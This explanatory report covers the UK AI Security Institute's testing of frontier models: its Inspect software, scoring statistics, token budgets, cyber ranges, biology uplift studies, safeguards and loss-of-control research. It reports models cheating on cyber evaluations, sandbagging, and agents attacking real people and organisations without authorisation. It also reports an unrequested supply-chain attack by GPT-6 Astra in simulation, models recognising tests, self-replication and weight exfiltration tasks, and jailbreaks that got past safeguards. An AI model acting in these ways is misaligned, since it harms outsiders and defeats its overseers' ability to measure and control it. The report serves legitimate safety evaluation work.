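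The testers also need a human score for comparison. Experts scored 38% on AISI's biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions. The expert group could include people with at least four years in biosecurity policy, who may know less about laboratory work than the PhD-level scientists usually mentioned in discussions of these results. AISI says models beat the experts by up to 60%, which is relative to the experts' own score, so a model that did 60% better in biology would get about 61% of the marks. For cyber tasks, AISI relied on experts' estimates of how long a person would need.

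Finally, the Institute sends its findings to the developer and to officials.

### Inspect

The Institute runs many of its tests on Inspect, its free testing software. The documentation, AISI's *Inspect*, describes its main parts:

- Datasets hold the tasks and, where there is one, the correct answer.
- Solvers set out how the model works on a task, from a single prompt to a long series of steps.
- Tools let the model act, for example by running code or searching the web.
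- Scorers mark the result, by a fixed rule or with another model as judge.
- Model connections let testers swap one company's model for another and keep everything else the same.

Inspect can also run a model's code in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits the damage the code can do.

The AI Security Institute's blog dates the public release of Inspect to 21 April 2024, while *Inspect AI* (2024), an archive entry for the software, gives 10 May. In the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*, Hogarth said that cooperation on testing needed "a shared, accessible approach to evaluations". He also called the release a way to give back to open-source AI developers, whose work had inspired the Institute.

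The government hoped for a wide range of users, and OECD's *Inspect* lists start-ups, academics, AI developers and governments. In November 2024 AISI added Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests that includes most of the ones developers commonly report. According to AISI, more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect's main package by June 2026, when it also published a guide to the rest of its testing infrastructure. The number of contributors shows considerable interest among programmers, but not how many organisations rely on Inspect for decisions.

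### Why one score can mislead

Suppose one model solves a task in three attempts out of ten and another in six out of ten. Ten attempts are too few to show that the second model is better. Wilson's method, a standard formula that works for small samples, gives a 95% interval for the true success rate of roughly 11% to 60% for the first model and 31% to 83% for the second. The intervals overlap, so the two models could be equally good. If they were, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about a quarter of the time. With 30 and 60 successes in 100 attempts, the intervals would be about 22% to 40% and 50% to 69%, and the second model would clearly be better.

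Ten failures in a row are also weak evidence that a model can't do a task. A model that succeeds on average once in a hundred attempts has about a 90% chance of failing all ten, and an attacker with time and money can make hundreds of attempts.

In the Trends Report, AISI averaged success rates over many tasks and estimated the uncertainty from how much the rates varied between tasks. This method works for a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks but not for The Last Ones, a single simulated attack on a network that AISI divides into 32 steps.

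Uncertainty matters most near a safety threshold, the score at which a developer has promised to take extra precautions. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a threshold of 25% correct answers. Few people would call a model that scores 24.9% harmless and one that scores 25.1% dangerous, but a single score with no estimate of its uncertainty doesn't help them decide how to judge either model.

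Their remedy, also called HiBayES, is a statistical model that pools sparse results. Test results have a nested structure, with repeated attempts at each question, questions within subjects, and several AI models answering the same questions. HiBayES treats each attempt as a weighted coin toss with success probability *p*. In simplified form:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = the AI model's general level + an adjustment for the subject + an adjustment for the question

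HiBayES assumes that the adjustments for different subjects come from a common distribution, and estimates how far they spread. The fewer results a subject has, the more its estimate moves towards the average of the others. Suppose an AI model succeeds about half the time on similar tasks, and this information counts as much as ten attempts. Three successes in ten then give an estimate of (3 + 5) ÷ (10 + 10), or 40%, and thirty in a hundred give (30 + 5) ÷ (100 + 10), or about 32%.

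Luettgau and colleagues recommend the method for tests with fewer than 20 results, which are common because a single hard task can cost hundreds of dollars. However, the method assumes that the pooled tasks are alike, so it can make a model with one unusual and dangerous skill look more ordinary than it is. The improvement over simpler methods also varies. When AISI's accompanying blog post, *HiBayES*, compared two AI models across many subjects, ordinary tests found similar differences, and the method mainly helped by showing the uncertainty more clearly.

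*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) introduced another tool, optstop, which stops making attempts once the plausible range for the score is narrower than a chosen width, such as five percentage points. In nine trial settings, it would have cut about 2,000 planned attempts by between 57% and 97%, while changing the final score by 0.6 percentage points on average. When the success rate is below 1%, optstop requires a range five times narrower, to avoid missing rare successes. None of the nine settings had a rate that low, so Pilditch tested this precaution separately.

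### More computing, higher scores

Testers also limit how many tokens a model may use on a task. This keeps costs down, but a model that runs out of tokens fails the task even if it could have solved it with more.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI's March 2026 study with the testing company Irregular, found that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain cost more than the last. A run at the 50-million limit still cost only about $10 on average, and always less than $60. An ordinary criminal group could afford that, so the extra capability matters for criminal attacks as well as attacks by states.

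McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested whether the same holds outside hacking. They gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 much larger budgets on five public tests, and ran each task five times under each of two sets of rules. The table compares scores at the top of the usual budget range with scores at the new limit.

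| Test | Subject | Usual budget in tokens | New limit | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Software | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

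The FrontierMath gain is uncertain because it rests on 12 problems and varied greatly between models. The software gains were small mostly because the starting budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from the summer of 2026, started from a much smaller budget and reported a rise of about 25% on the two software tests between 1 million and 10 million tokens. HealthBench is the real exception, since a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

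The rules for submitting answers also affected the results. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per run and counted the run as a success if any of them was right. One set of rules also let the model see whether each answer was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most tests. Allowing many answers makes sense for hacking, because an attacker can see whether a break-in has worked, but it makes less sense for medicine, where a patient wouldn't know which answer to trust.

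Small token budgets also lower estimates of how fast AI is improving. One common measure of progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a set success rate. For the best models on AISI's cyber tasks, the horizon at 80% success was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because the smaller one cut off the longest tasks first and newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

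AISI now tests models at several budgets and reports how success changes between them. It is also trying to find the smallest budget beyond which a model stops solving new tasks, and to predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones.

### Reading the transcripts

A score doesn't show why a model failed, so the Institute also studies transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did during a test. Staff analysed 6,390 transcripts for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* and found refusals and faulty use of tools, either of which can make a capable model look weak. The Institute has since released two programs for analysing transcripts, Inspect Scout and Transect.

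Transcripts can also show that a score is too high. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut the testers did not intend may score well without using the skill being tested.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI's Trends Report brought together two years of tests on models released between 2022 and October 2025. It covered cyber skills, chemistry and biology, autonomy, safeguards, loss of control, effects on society and the gap between open and closed models.

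AISI left out the models' names to avoid ranking companies. Most of its charts plot the best result so far, so they don't show when a new model does worse than its predecessor. AISI later found that newer models did worse on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks, depending on the test. AISI also withheld the details of its high-risk tasks and left out some of its methods.

The report's summary equates apprentice level with less than a year's experience, but its glossary gives one to three years. AISI also plotted models by their first release date, even where it had tested a later version of a model from before 2025, and acknowledged that this could make progress look slower than it was.

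AISI promised regular editions. As of 25 November 2026, its blog listed no second edition, although separate posts had updated parts of the first, such as the gap between open and closed models on cyber tasks.

### Can tests show that a model is safe?

The Ada Lovelace Institute criticised AISI's approach in 2024, and much of AISI's later work supports a narrower version of that criticism. When a model succeeds at a task, the result shows that it can do the task under the test conditions, but a failure doesn't show that it can't. This undermines safety cases that rely on a model lacking an ability.

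In the Trends Report, AISI admitted that it might be underestimating models, since it often could not fine-tune them, did not give them the largest possible budgets and did not always build a special scaffold. The 2026 budget results supported this. AISI responds by raising the budget until scores stop improving, which makes a failure stronger evidence that a model can't do the task. But McFadyen and colleagues warn that scores can also level off because of the scaffold or the rules of the test, so a better set-up might still raise them.

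Tests can also overstate the danger because, as AISI acknowledges, they leave out practical obstacles such as cost, delays and the difficulty of fitting AI into real operations. AISI therefore runs studies in which people with no scientific training attempt laboratory work with and without a model's help. These studies are closer to real misuse, but slower and harder to repeat for every new model.

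Better statistics and larger budgets do little to guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Models can do this when researchers instruct them to. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts for signs of unprompted sandbagging and found no written reasoning about underperforming. In a few cases, models showed in their text that they recognised the test, and they behaved differently. The search relied on an automated monitor, and AISI accepts that models may be sandbagging in ways it can't detect.

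## Testing for misuse: cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, crime

The Institute has kept its two original misuse subjects, cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons. The UK government singled these out in February 2024 because either could cause harm on a large scale. The Institute added crime in 2025, and its publications on that subject have mostly described its methods.

### The first results, May 2024

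The first published results covered five models, which AISI identified only by colour. Newer models have long since surpassed them, so the results are out of date.

AISI tested models' cyber attack skills on 83 capture-the-flag puzzles from a competition for high-school students, 12 from one for university students, and ten private ones written by experts. Each model had three attempts at each puzzle and passed if any of them worked. The best models solved more than half of the school puzzles. On the university puzzles, they could sometimes work out what an unfamiliar program did, but they made no progress on the other types. The models did about as well on the private puzzles, which could not have been in their training data, as on the public ones, so they had probably not just memorised solutions.

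AISI tested models with more than 600 private questions on biology and chemistry. Some imitated beginners' questions, which are hard to answer well because they often contain a mistaken assumption that the model has to identify. Most of the models did about as well as human experts, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. An AI model marked the answers. It rarely accepted an answer that a human marker had rejected, but it was less reliable on partly correct answers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.52 against human markers, who scored 0.8 with each other.

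AISI wrote that none of this showed whether a model was "safe" or "unsafe". It promised longer and more realistic cyber tests, and trials comparing people working with and without a model's help. It has since done both.

### From puzzles to simulated networks

A capture-the-flag puzzle tests one skill at a time. A real attacker has to link dozens of steps across many computers, which can take a skilled person days or weeks. AISI therefore began building cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from beginning to end.

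AISI also kept using the puzzles, and models' scores on them rose quickly. In late 2023 the best models completed under 9% of apprentice-level tasks. In its December 2025 Trends Report, AISI put the figure at 50%. No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

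The cyber ranges were harder. The Trends Report described one with nine flags, where models were getting better at finding the easiest of the first three but seldom found the other two. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, which goes from scouting a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview finished the range in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

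Mythos Preview failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on systems that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial systems.

Anthropic then gave AISI a later version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The improvement on The Last Ones could be luck, but the completions of Cooling Tower are a somewhat better sign of real improvement. AISI concluded that a developer can make a model noticeably more capable without releasing a new one. A test before release may therefore not describe the version people are using six months later.

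Both ranges were easy targets in some respects, because they had no human defenders and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access. AISI also expected that undefended ranges would stop showing differences between the best models, and promised new ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

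### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range so far is Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its security. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no route planted by its designers for the attacker to find.

AISI announced on 1 December 2026 that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

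| Range | Model | Completed runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

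A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run stopped early because of an unrelated technical fault.

The models had to gain administrator control of the research part of the network, and AISI gave them no other guidance. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is probably its fastest run. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

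The test had several weaknesses, most of which AISI reported itself:

- It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe what an ordinary customer could do.
- A setup error gave the models more access to the internal network than AISI had intended, although they still had no passwords. The results therefore say little about whether they could have broken in from outside.
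- The range had automated protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. AISI has yet to report a range with the real-time defence it promised in April.
- AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now use.

AISI nevertheless called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve them. This fairly describes the models' skill, but it is less useful to a company estimating its chances of stopping an attack, because a security team might have noticed a model that spent 15 hours experimenting on the company's network.

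Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, took a similar view. He wrote that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones. He advised organisations to review any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier.

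AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access. It had paused its highest-risk cyber tests after agents with internet access acted against real people, and it resumed most testing around the start of October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026).

None of these tests measured how much a model helps a human attacker. In its 2025 agenda, the AI Security Institute (AISI) planned studies comparing how well less skilled people complete cyber tasks with AI and with only the internet. It had announced no results on its blog by late October 2026. For now, AISI has much better evidence about what models can do alone than about how much they would help an amateur.

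### How fast cyber skills are growing

AISI also uses its shorter cyber tasks to track how quickly models are improving. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with 80% success. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes, with a token budget that AISI kept small so that models could be compared.

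In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, which it described as an upper bound on the doubling time. In February 2026, after testing newer models, it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

The difference is larger than it looks. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, in a year it grows by a factor of

2^(12 ÷ *d*)

Doubling every eight months means growing by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, each year. Doubling every 4.7 months means growing by a factor of about 5.9. At the slower rate, 16 minutes would become 45 minutes after one year and a little over two hours after two. At the faster rate, it would become 94 minutes after one year and a little over nine hours after two.

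Other researchers have made similar estimates. By AISI's calculation, results on software tasks from METR, a research non-profit, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on tests that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, ran with the help of ten security professionals.

| Source | Subject | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
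|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR, calculated by AISI | Software, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

The three estimates that start in 2024 agree fairly well, although they use different tasks. AISI also tested whether its own figure depended on any one model by leaving out one model at a time. The doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, which corresponds to growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times a year.

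The larger problem is that the tasks have become too easy. AISI has only six that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, even on the small budget. Both models did much better than either trend had predicted, but AISI could not tell whether this was a faster trend or a one-off jump.

In its May post, AISI claimed that the length of cyber tasks models can complete had doubled within months rather than years. It declined to predict how fast progress would continue, when AI would reach a particular level, or how well models would perform against real, defended systems. In December it went further, writing that there was "currently no evidence to suggest that this acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down", The Jakarta Post reported. That is still weaker than a forecast, because a trend can end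 without earlier signs of slowing.

Burnham went further on 30 November, when he warned the Liaison Committee that AI was advancing towards systems that could build themselves without human control. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* traces his comments to the Institute's research on doubling times. But those figures are for hacking tasks, and a model that is good at hacking is not necessarily able to do AI research, so Burnham's warning needs other evidence as well.

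ITPro also reported that the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. This suggests that real attackers are using these skills, although the number also depends on how often victims recognise and report the use of AI.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the trained model. They can't then withdraw the copies or repair their safeguards, so it matters how soon these models can do what the best closed ones can.

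AISI's estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models has shrunk. It found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged by six to ten months on cyber tasks. In the summer of 2026 it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, chosen as likely leaders among open-weight models, and found that they performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. In July the British and American institutes jointly tested another open-weight model, Kimi K3, and found it behind the leading American closed models.

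If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a model four to seven months behind the best closed model can complete tasks about a third to just over half as long.

Haigh used a slightly narrower range of four to six months and expected open-weight models to match Astra's cyber skills during 2027. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so with a lag of four to seven months, open-weight models would catch up between January and April 2027. The estimate depends on the gap staying the same for a model that was itself a large jump, and on developers publishing models this capable, which they might decide not to do.

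### Biology and chemistry

The public results for biology and chemistry are older than those for cyber attacks. Most come from the Trends Report and cover models released up to October 2025.

Since 2024, AISI has moved from testing what models know to testing whether they can help with practical work. Models first beat PhD-level researchers on its open-ended biology questions at the start of 2024. Late that year, AISI first saw models write laboratory instructions good enough to follow. Models first beat experts at troubleshooting experiments in mid-2024, and by the end of 2025 every frontier model AISI tested could do so. The best model scored almost 90% higher than the experts, who got 44% of the marks in biology, which implies a score of around 83%.

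Models took longer to outperform experts at troubleshooting experiments from images. AISI gave models photographs of the sort a beginner might take when an experiment goes wrong. Until mid-2025 the models' advice was far worse than a PhD student in a relevant laboratory could give, but that summer models beat the experts for the first time. This matters for misuse because a beginner may not know how to describe the problem in words.

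AISI also found that AI agents could look up much of the data for a common genetic design task, but could not reliably complete the design from start to finish.

AISI also studied novices, because a high test score would matter less if people without training couldn't use a model's advice. In one study, non-experts wrote instructions for a laboratory procedure involving viruses, some with a frontier model and some with only the internet. The odds of writing workable instructions were 4.7 times as high in the group with the model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

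The 4.7 figure compares the two groups' odds, the ratio of successes to failures, so it does not mean that the AI group was 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, odds of one to four, the result would imply that about 54% of the AI group did. If only 5% had, it would imply about 20%. AISI did not give the actual percentages in the Trends Report, so readers can't tell whether the model made a rare success common.

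In its laboratory studies, AISI found that novices could succeed at hard tasks when they had access to a language model, and that those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. The Trends Report gives no figures for these studies and no success rate for a group without a model. Heavier use may also not have caused the success, since more determined or better organised people may have been more likely both to consult the model often and to succeed.

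Together, these studies are reasonable evidence that models can help beginners with parts of laboratory science. None of them tests whether someone could make a weapon, which would also take materials, equipment and time. AISI would have good reason not to publish the results of such a test.

AISI's two most recent posts on biology, both from 26 October 2026, extend the subject from general-purpose chatbots to specialised biological models. One deals with open-weight protein models, which developers can try to make safer by removing hazardous material from the training data. AISI found that this worked and left the model's other abilities mostly intact, but that the protection might not survive further training by someone else. The finding is important for open-weight models because other safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model.

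In the other post, AISI tested whether AI coding agents could recreate published biological tools from limited information. Some developers let only approved researchers use such tools. If an agent can rebuild a tool from the scientific paper about it, restricting access to the original will achieve much less, and developers may also have to consider what they publish.

### Crime

Crime is the newest part of the misuse work. The team that Kyle announced in February 2025 starts by working with the Home Office, the police and national security officials to write threat models, which describe how particular kinds of criminals might use AI to harm people in Britain. The main question is whether a model gives criminals substantially more help than they could already find on the internet, including the dark web.

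The AI Security Institute's 2025 research agenda describes its early tests of whether AI models would help with crimes. Working with other parts of government, the team wrote a set of requests. Some were plainly criminal, such as one asking how to embezzle money from a company without auditors noticing, while others could have had an innocent purpose. The team expanded the set by rewording and repeating the requests, then gave them to several models. Another AI model sorted the replies into refusals, insubstantial answers and substantial ones. The team took many substantial answers as a sign that the developer had not trained its model well enough to refuse, and reported the gaps to the company.

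Unlike the cyber tests, these tests measure whether a model will comply with a request. A model that refuses every request may still contain a great deal of information about fraud, and a substantial answer may be no better than web search results. AISI acknowledged that its tests covered only willingness to comply, and only with single text requests. A real fraudster would ask follow-up questions and might need a fake voice or picture.

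The institute planned to give models longer tasks and compare the results with those of people using an internet search. Early in 2026 it published a framework for measuring how much text-based models can help with three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. It also planned to test audio, images and video, for example in impersonation scams. In February 2026 it began a partnership with ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, on the security of voice AI.

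AISI is looking for ways to combat the risk of child sexual abuse material from both closed and open models. The approach it published in December 2025 relies on partnerships with government and outside experts to prevent people from making and spreading this material. Open models are harder to address because no company can monitor what people do with a copy on their own computer.

The Institute may have done more than this for the Home Office and the police, but according to the public record it is still developing its tests in this area.

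### Safeguards

These results would worry governments less if developers could reliably stop their models from helping attackers. In 2024 AISI found that simple attacks could get every model it tested to answer almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts. By the time of the Trends Report, it had tested many more systems and found attacks that bypassed the safeguards of every one across a range of harmful requests.

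The attacks had become much harder to find in at least one case. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to get past the older system's safeguards and more than seven hours to get past the newer one's, roughly 40 times as long. AISI expected that a novice would need far longer.

The comparison covers only two systems, in the area that companies defend most heavily. AISI usually found it much easier to get past safeguards on other subjects, and basic attacks still worked on some recent systems. More capable models were hardly any harder to attack. In a public competition that AISI helped to run, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted. The effort a company had put into its defences mattered most. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated attack that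 worked against the best-defended systems, so the hours an expert needs may become a less useful measure of safety.

Seven hours would not stop a determined group with expert help. AISI argues that safeguards give governments and companies time to prepare for a capability before everyone has it. For cyber attacks, its estimate of the open-weight lag suggests that this period is now four to seven months.

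## Testing for loss of human control

Loss of control was on the Institute's list of subjects from the start, but the government wrote about it more cautiously than about the others. In the founding paper of November 2023, DSIT stated as fact that chatbots had encouraged harmful actions and given biased advice, but attributed the fear that humanity could lose control of advanced systems to "some experts". In a written statement to Parliament in February 2025, Kyle added that nobody yet knew the full extent of the danger from the models themselves.

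Models became good enough at working alone for testers to measure many of the abilities that a loss of human control would require. Then, in July 2026, AI agents in one of the Institute's tests acted against real people and organisations without permission. By the end of 2026, the Institute's directors were warning the prime minister about loss of control, and he wanted the G20 to act.

### Breaking a disaster into parts

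Researchers cannot cause a catastrophe to test for one, a problem they share with engineers in nuclear power and aviation. The AI Security Institute borrowed two methods from those fields for the autonomous systems strand of its 2025 agenda.

Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works backwards through its causes. Engineers mark whether an event needs all of its causes at once or only one of them. Suppose a reactor overheats only if its main and backup pumps both fail, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing. The chance of overheating is then 1% × 1%, or one in 10,000. If either failure were enough, it would be about 2%.

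System-theoretic process analysis treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts map who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back, then look for instructions that could be wrong, late or missing. The method suits AI because a model could cause harm even if every component worked as designed.

To find out which barriers matter, Institute staff talk regularly to frontier developers about the controls the companies use now and expect to use later, and sketch safety cases for future models to see where the argument for safety would fail. They then ask which abilities would let a model get past those barriers.

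Next, staff split each worrying ability into smaller ones and map them in a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of boxes and arrows in which no path loops back to its start. They then write tests for the smaller abilities, often using imitation websites and networks so that a model can show a skill without affecting real systems.

Testing the parts of a dangerous task separately gives the Institute earlier warning than one test of the whole task would. A model that can't complete the task may already manage half of the parts, and testers can track its progress on the rest. But the tests cover only the routes to loss of control that the staff have thought of.

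### RepliBench

RepliBench is the fullest published example of the method. It covers self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps running there without human help. A model that could do this would be hard to switch off, because shutting down one copy would leave the others running.

According to the agenda, the benchmark had 50 tasks meant to cover every part of the problem the staff had identified. In one task, the model had to copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, out of a protected system while doing an ordinary job, with a second AI model acting as the guard. The Institute believed no other benchmark covered the risk so completely.

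Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the success rate on the Institute's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The Institute still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. They had trouble with later stages of the process, such as obtaining new computing power and keeping access to it. The Institute also had no evidence of a model trying to copy itself spontaneously.

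A 60% average success rate across stages can overstate a model's ability to replicate itself, because replication requires every stage to succeed. A model that succeeds 60% of the time at each of four independent stages would complete all four in about 13% of attempts (0.6⁴). A model that succeeds 80% of the time at three stages and never at the fourth has the same average but can't replicate.

If only one or two weak stages hold a model back, a modest improvement in those stages could matter far more than the same improvement elsewhere, but it would barely raise the average score. The score for the weakest stage is therefore a better warning sign than the average.

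The two-year trend also covers only models released up to October 2025. Models have since become much better at long cyber tasks, which require some of the same skills, so the 60% figure is probably out of date.

### What models tend to do

In its agenda, the Institute said it aimed to make sure that models "either do not attempt to cause catastrophic events or are unable to do so". RepliBench addresses only what models are able to do. Propensity evaluations address what they attempt, by putting a model in a situation where it could misbehave and recording what it does.

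In May 2025 the Institute was still planning these evaluations. It wanted to know whether models tried to preserve themselves, get round controls or cause catastrophic harm directly. It also planned to study "instrumental behaviour", where a model pursues something useful for many goals, such as more resources or access.

The first results on its blog came six months later, in November 2025, when AISI published alignment tests of three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an unreleased version of Opus 4.5. In April 2026 it published tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. This matters because companies hope to use AI to make later models safe, and a model that deliberately did this research badly could weaken the checks on its successors. Another study that month looked at how a model's surroundings affect whether it acts against its user's intentions.

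The government gave a reassuring summary of the results up to the end of 2025 in its press release on the Trends Report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. It said that early signs of abilities linked to autonomy had appeared only in controlled experiments, and that no model in the Institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. The 2026 results were worse. In July the Institute found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, and in September it reported that an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

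Cheating on a test is very different from escaping human control, but in both cases the model pursues a goal by means that the people in charge did not intend.

Propensity is harder to measure than ability, partly because the worst behaviour may be rare. If a model does something dangerous once in a thousand runs, testers need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If a company ran the model ten million times, the behaviour would occur about 10,000 times. The Institute planned to research more efficient ways of finding rare behaviour.

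The other difficulty is that a model may behave better when it knows it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of cases when it thinks a situation is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, testers will measure 0.2%, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests won't correct this, because the extra runs have the same bias.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that treats the scenario as a game might do things it would refuse to do to real people. Either way, testers can't tell how far the result applies outside the test.

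It is difficult to hide the nature of a test from an AI model. In April 2026 AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox on its research platform and took steps to conceal the agent's location from it. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. AISI can use such studies to make its tests more convincing, but more capable models will probably notice more about their surroundings.

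### The incident of July 2026

The Institute got a different kind of evidence by accident. In July 2026, during what AISI described as a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The agents could reach outsiders without breaking out of anything because the Institute had given them internet access for the test.

The Institute disclosed the incident that summer, and on 1 October it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

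On 23 October the Institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, an analysis of why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued a supply-chain attack. Such an attack tampers with software or a service that the real target relies on. The Institute drew wider lessons about model behaviour and oversight, and so did not attribute the whole incident to its own security. A safer test environment limits the damage but does not remove the model's tendency to pursue such attacks.

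A similar case had already occurred at OpenAI in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. On 4 September the chair of a Commons committee wrote to the government about it in a letter published on the UK Parliament website. The chair asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, whether voluntary commitments were still enough, and how confident the government was that developers were testing their models thoroughly enough before release. The Institute's own incident makes that last question harder to answer, because its staff are supposed to be unusually good at such tests and still exposed outsiders to harm.

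### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

In September the Institute tested for the same kind of behaviour in a fully simulated setting, running GPT-6 Astra before its release with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. The Next Web reported that the model completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra's rate is more than four times as high, but the figures depend on skill as well as tendency. A run counts only if the model completes the attack, so a weaker model that tried and failed would get the same score as one that never tried. The Zero Energy results later showed that Astra is much better at hacking than Sol, which may explain some of the increase.

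An agent that does damage in 29% of runs is dangerous whether it is more inclined to attack or better at it. But developers need to know which it is, because training a model to stay within its instructions is different from limiting what it can access.

The problem appeared in Anthropic's Mythos 5 in the October analysis and in OpenAI's Astra in the simulation, so it is not confined to one company. The results do not show which model is worse, because the tests differed.

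### The October post on best practice

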